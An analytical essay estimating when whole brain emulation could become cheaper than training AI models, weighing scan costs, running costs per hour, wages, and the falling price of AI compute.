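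The $100 million scan comes from another talk at the workshop, in which Robert McIntyre of Nectome proposed that a project could scan every synapse in a human brain within a year for less than that amount, according to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). $100 million is about a thousandth of what the cheaper electron microscopes would cost. Logan Collins suggested that one purpose-built X-ray beamline could image a human brain in about a year, using tissue expanded to four times its width. The voxels would be 300 nm wide in the expanded tissue, or 75 nm in the original brain. That is several times coarser than the 13 nm that Collins and two colleagues recommended a year later, and Collins acknowledged that images good enough for tracing might take longer.

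The LessWrong memo gives a much less hopeful estimate for X-rays, which is that a related method, ptychographic tomography, would need millions of years to image a human brain at the speeds demonstrated so far. Neither estimate rules out the other, because they concern different techniques and one describes a machine that doesn't exist. Until somebody images a large piece of brain this way, $100 million is best treated as the price at which emulation would start to compete with ordinary training runs.

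Modelling a human brain, which includes fitting the model and finding the brain's rules of plasticity, might cost $10 billion, near the middle of the estimated range. Adding this brings the fixed cost to $14 billion, equal to the price of 10^28 FLOP, so the 28 years fall to zero. The risk of failure also raises the fixed cost. If half of all scans failed and projects had to start again, the average cost of a successful scan would double to $8 billion, and training would have to take nearly 6 × 10^27 FLOP to cost as much.

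Research also raises T, perhaps tenfold for a developer that has to discover its own training recipe. A network that takes 10^28 FLOP to train would then cost $140 billion, and an emulation with $10 billion of modelling would be cheaper for about 360 copy-years. At 10^26 FLOP, T would rise to $1.4 billion, which is still less than the cost of the scan.

### One person or many

The fixed cost of emulation also depends on how many different people the buyer wants. If R is the research that all the emulations share and s is what each new person adds, then

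S = R + n·s

for n people. At Schons's "tens of billions" for each later human connectome, a hundred specialists might cost $2 trillion before any of them did any work. For the same money, a developer could pay for 1.4 × 10^30 FLOP of training.

Copying one person many times avoids scanning a new brain for each emulation. *Replication Ethics* (2017) concludes that scanning one brain and making N copies would take fewer resources than scanning N brains. This is surely right, but each copy still needs a computer to run on. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) puts the price of an H100 at around $30,000, so the 20,000 chips for one emulation would cost $600 million. The most optimistic estimate for the microscopes, which assumes each is used for its full five years, is $800 million per brain. At those prices, the hardware for a second copy would cost three-quarters as much as the microscopes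 for imaging a second brain.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* also notes that a developer can pick the best of its trained systems and copy only that one. An emulation project could do the same by choosing an outstanding lawyer to scan. An hour of that emulation's work could be worth several hours of an ordinary lawyer's, but far fewer than the thousands needed to make up for the difference between e and m.

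### Making emulations cheaper to run

The $40,000 an hour is mostly the price of memory. Michael Andregg of Fathom Radiant argued at the workshop that such estimates often leave out communication, and he priced networking equipment at $10 per gigabit per second. An average neuron has about 2,000 synapses. If each synapse were on a different chip and each message took 8 bytes, a brain whose neurons fired once a second would need about 11 million gigabits per second. The equipment would cost $110 million, compared with $600 million for the chips. Communication therefore probably doesn't change e much at that firing rate, although delays between chips could still slow the emulation.

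A smaller network trained to imitate the emulation might need only Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s and cost about $5 an hour to run, though S would then have to include the cost of training it. At that price, m is no longer negligible and the comparison is much closer. Anthropic spent about $22 an hour on each of its automated researchers, so a $5 emulation that could do the same work would save $17 an hour. Compared with a network that took 10^26 FLOP to train, those savings would cover the scan's extra cost after about 26,000 copy-years. A large company could use that much work in a year or two.

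This is the only set of assumptions so far under which an emulation is cheaper than a typical 2026 model at large scale. The result depends on comparing the customer's price for the AI with the hardware cost alone for the emulation. Anthropic's own cost for the automated researcher was probably no more than $4 an hour, which is less than $5, and at that cost the emulation never becomes cheaper.

Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, gave a general reason to expect AI to keep needing fewer resources than brain emulation. An AI could work directly with high-level representations, so the resources it needs need not depend much on the billions of neural firings a brain uses to arrive at them. Sandberg allowed for an exception if the human way of thinking is the best way, or the easiest to implement. An emulation that saves resources by no longer simulating neurons and synapses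 also loses most of what made it a copy of the brain's method, which makes the two approaches nearly the same.

### Wages and AI prices

The LessWrong memo compares emulations with the people they would replace, assuming that a senior knowledge worker costs about $200 an hour. An emulation costs $40,000 an hour and might run at one to five times human speed, so the work a person does in an hour would cost $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times the wage.

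Some of the differences between the two sides favour the emulation. The memo leaves out the cost of the scan. Its lower figure also assumes that the chips can run the emulation at five times human speed without extra hardware, but their memory may be too slow for more than about three times human speed. Employers also don't pay for the hours their employees sleep, but they would pay to run the computer while an emulation slept. If the emulation worked for eight hours in every 24 and the computer ran all day, each working hour would cost $120,000. Engineers could save the state of a rested copy and restart it every morning, but it wouldn't remember the previous day's work.

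To cost $200, the emulation would have to run at human speed on 100 H100s. Together these hold 8 terabytes, which is less than half a bit for each of the brain's synapses. So an emulation that stores its synapses can't match a senior worker's wage at 2026 hardware prices, however efficient the software is.

Emulations compare even worse with AI on cost. At $10 to $30 per million output tokens, a leading model can write a 2,000-word memo (about 3,000 tokens) for a few cents. An emulated person would need several hours at $40,000 per hour. The LessWrong memo puts the cost ratio at about a million.

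That comparison makes AI look cheaper than it is, because it counts only the words of the finished memo. A person who spends several hours on a memo is mostly reading and thinking, and a model that did the same would use far more tokens. The $22 an hour for an automated researcher includes this reading and thinking, and at that rate the emulation is about 1,800 times as expensive. On the other hand, the AI company's price includes its profit and some of its research costs, which the emulation's price leaves out. A fair ratio is probably in the thousands or tens of thousands.

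According to the memo, the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead serve 1,250 to 2,500 instances of a leading model, at 8 to 16 chips each. The memo forecasts bigger models, and if each instance needed 100 chips, the number would fall to 200. But an instance usually answers many users at once. If arithmetic were the only limit, 20,000 H100s could run about 880,000 copies of a model with 450 billion active parameters, at 10 tokens a second each. The memo's number is therefore a cautious estimate of the AI work the buyer gives up.

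### How quickly AI gets cheaper

All these figures are for 2026, and they are changing at very different rates. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with the cheapest model available at the time has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

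The rate of decline varies with the task and over time. Prices fell by a factor of 16 to 19 a year for mathematics and 7 to 10 for games. They fell by a factor of about 75 a year when a level of performance was new, but 4.7 a year two years later. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), uses five benchmarks, which leave out some of the cost of getting work done. One reader commented that real work also involves retries, checking and human approval, and expected its price to fall much more slowly. Another suspected that investors were subsidising the prices. Anthropic's accounts are evidence against a subsidy for running models, since its computing for customers costs at most 18 cents per dollar of revenue.

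Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 posted prices and found a much slower decline of about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%) from January 2025 to July 2026. Prices adjusted for quality didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026.

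Much of the difference comes from what each study measures. Zhu estimated how list prices vary with ability across the whole market, while Roodman and Bye tracked only the cheapest way to reach a given score. Their method comes closer to measuring what a buyer of a fixed amount of work would pay. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task and couldn't establish that it had fallen. But the task-price data covered only 14 of the 87 models on the frontier that Epoch AI used, and the number of tokens each model needed came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so these data can't show that the 13-fold figure is wrong.

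The disagreement over m barely affects the break-even point. Cutting m from $4 to 30 cents an hour changes e − m by less than one part in 10,000. Changes in T, S and e matter much more.

### How the other costs move

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If memory improves as fast as arithmetic, this lowers the price of training an AI and of running an emulation equally, but it doesn't lower the price of the microscopes used to scan a brain.

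Training also benefits from better algorithms. If the computation needed for a given result keeps falling threefold a year, as Alexander found, then with cheaper chips the price of that result falls about 4.5-fold a year. After a year, a network that initially cost $14 billion to train would cost about $3 billion. The 28-year advantage at 10^28 FLOP would be gone after about ten months, when training would cost no more than a $4 billion scan. Starting from 10^32 FLOP, training would take seven years to become that cheap. These rates come from work on abilities that models already had, so they may not apply to something that nobody knows how to train.

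Falling chip prices do make it cheaper to keep an emulation running for years. One copy costs $350 million in its first year. If prices then fell by a third every year, as a 49% annual gain in performance per dollar implies, running it forever would cost only about $1.1 billion in total. The $10 billion saved at 10^28 FLOP could run nine copies indefinitely. But the owner would have little reason to run them for long, since within a year a competitor could train a network for less than the scan had cost and run it for a few dollars an hour.

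The largest training runs are still getting more expensive. Epoch AI finds that training costs at the frontier rise 3.5-fold a year, because developers spend the savings, and more, on better models. At that rate, a $140 million run would grow into a $4 billion one in less than three years. Nesov guesses that the run Anthropic put off until January 2027 would cost $2.1 billion. A single training run may soon cost more than an optimistic scan and so pass the first half of Cannell's test. The emulation still wouldn't be a good substitute, because the expensive model would have abilities that no one person has, and serving its many customers with emulations would use up the saving almost at once. If T were $8 billion, the saving would pay for about 11 copy-years.

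According to the LessWrong memo, very capable AI would make segmentation and proofreading almost free, but not tissue handling. The memo estimates that handling the tissue would take 1,000 to 2,000 full-time workers for a year-long scan, and that a three-month scan would need about four times as many workers and microscopes. So S could fall from hundreds of billions of dollars to a few billion, then stay there while T kept falling.

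The emulation route may also depend on the AI route. An AI that could trace a whole human brain unaided, design the experiments and find the rules of plasticity could also do a great deal of other skilled work, and its developers would have paid for its training before it made emulation affordable.

### If training minds proves very hard

Hanson's case for emulation depends on T staying enormous for the most valuable kinds of work, or having no finite value because AI developers can't find a method that works. Scanning would then be the better option at almost any price, since it requires much less understanding of how a mind works. At the 2023 workshop, Hanson suggested that an economy of cheap emulations might begin in the next century and replace the present one in less than ten years. Most of its workers would be copies of the most productive people and would earn subsistence wages.

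That last detail requires e to fall a long way. In a competitive market, copies would work for little more than they cost to run, so this economy could arise only if running an emulation cost less than hiring a person. If performance per dollar rose 49% a year, a cost of $40,000 an hour would fall to $200 in about 13 years. If memory improved only as fast as memory speed has, by 1.6 times every two years, the same fall would take about 22 years.

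Either would probably be soon enough. Schons guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation might cost about a billion dollars in the 2030s and the first human one tens of billions by the late 2040s, though the costs could be off by a factor of at least ten and the human date by decades. By 2048, the same two rates of improvement would cut the hourly cost to about $6 or $230. Extrapolating over 22 years is risky, but it shows that high running costs are a weaker objection to Hanson than they seem. An emulation that would cost 200 times a senior worker's wage on 2026 hardware might cost about the same as that wage, or much less, by the time engineers can first build it.

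The more serious objection concerns T. A commenter on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias wrote that software only vaguely inspired by biology is already everywhere, while detailed emulations of adult human brains don't remotely exist, and expected the software to stay ahead. Its current lead is weak evidence, since a method can lead for years and then stop improving. But developers would also have the 22 years it takes for emulations to become affordable to find better training methods. For Hanson to be right, some obstacle has to prevent them from doing so, despite all that work and extra computation, without also holding back neuroscience.

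Such an obstacle is most plausible for skills that leave few records and take a long time to test. An experienced negotiator may have learned over thirty years which concessions people regret, and none of it is written down. If training a network to do this took 10^31 FLOP, the 40,000 copy-years in the table would apply. The emulation would have a cost advantage for that work, even though other models could write the contracts for a few cents. But at $40,000 an hour, only very large deals would justify the expense, and the living negotiator would do the work for far less.

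### If only one person will do

Cannell's other motive for emulation, letting a particular person live on, doesn't involve parity with AGI. A buyer who wants that person's own memories and habits of thought to continue would find a network trained on the person's diary a poor substitute at any price. The buyer therefore doesn't need to compare the cost of emulation with T, only to decide whether they can afford S plus the running cost.

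If the scan costs the optimistic $4 billion and chip prices keep falling, one person's emulation might cost about $5 billion, excluding the cost of modelling. Preserving a brain costs little compared with scanning it, so the owner of a preserved brain, or a buyer acting for them, could save money by letting others pay for the research and scanning the tissue after prices had fallen. Running the emulation would also cost less by then. The saving depends on the tissue holding everything that later modellers turn out to need.

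An employer might also want a particular person, such as a surgeon whose patients come from all over the world. While the surgeon is alive, hiring them, even at several thousand dollars an hour, costs far less than running a copy, and scanning would kill them. A copy makes more sense after the surgeon has died, or for work that one person doesn't have time to do. A thousand hospitals could share a $4 billion scan for $4 million each. Each would then pay $80 million a year to run its copy for 2,000 hours a year.
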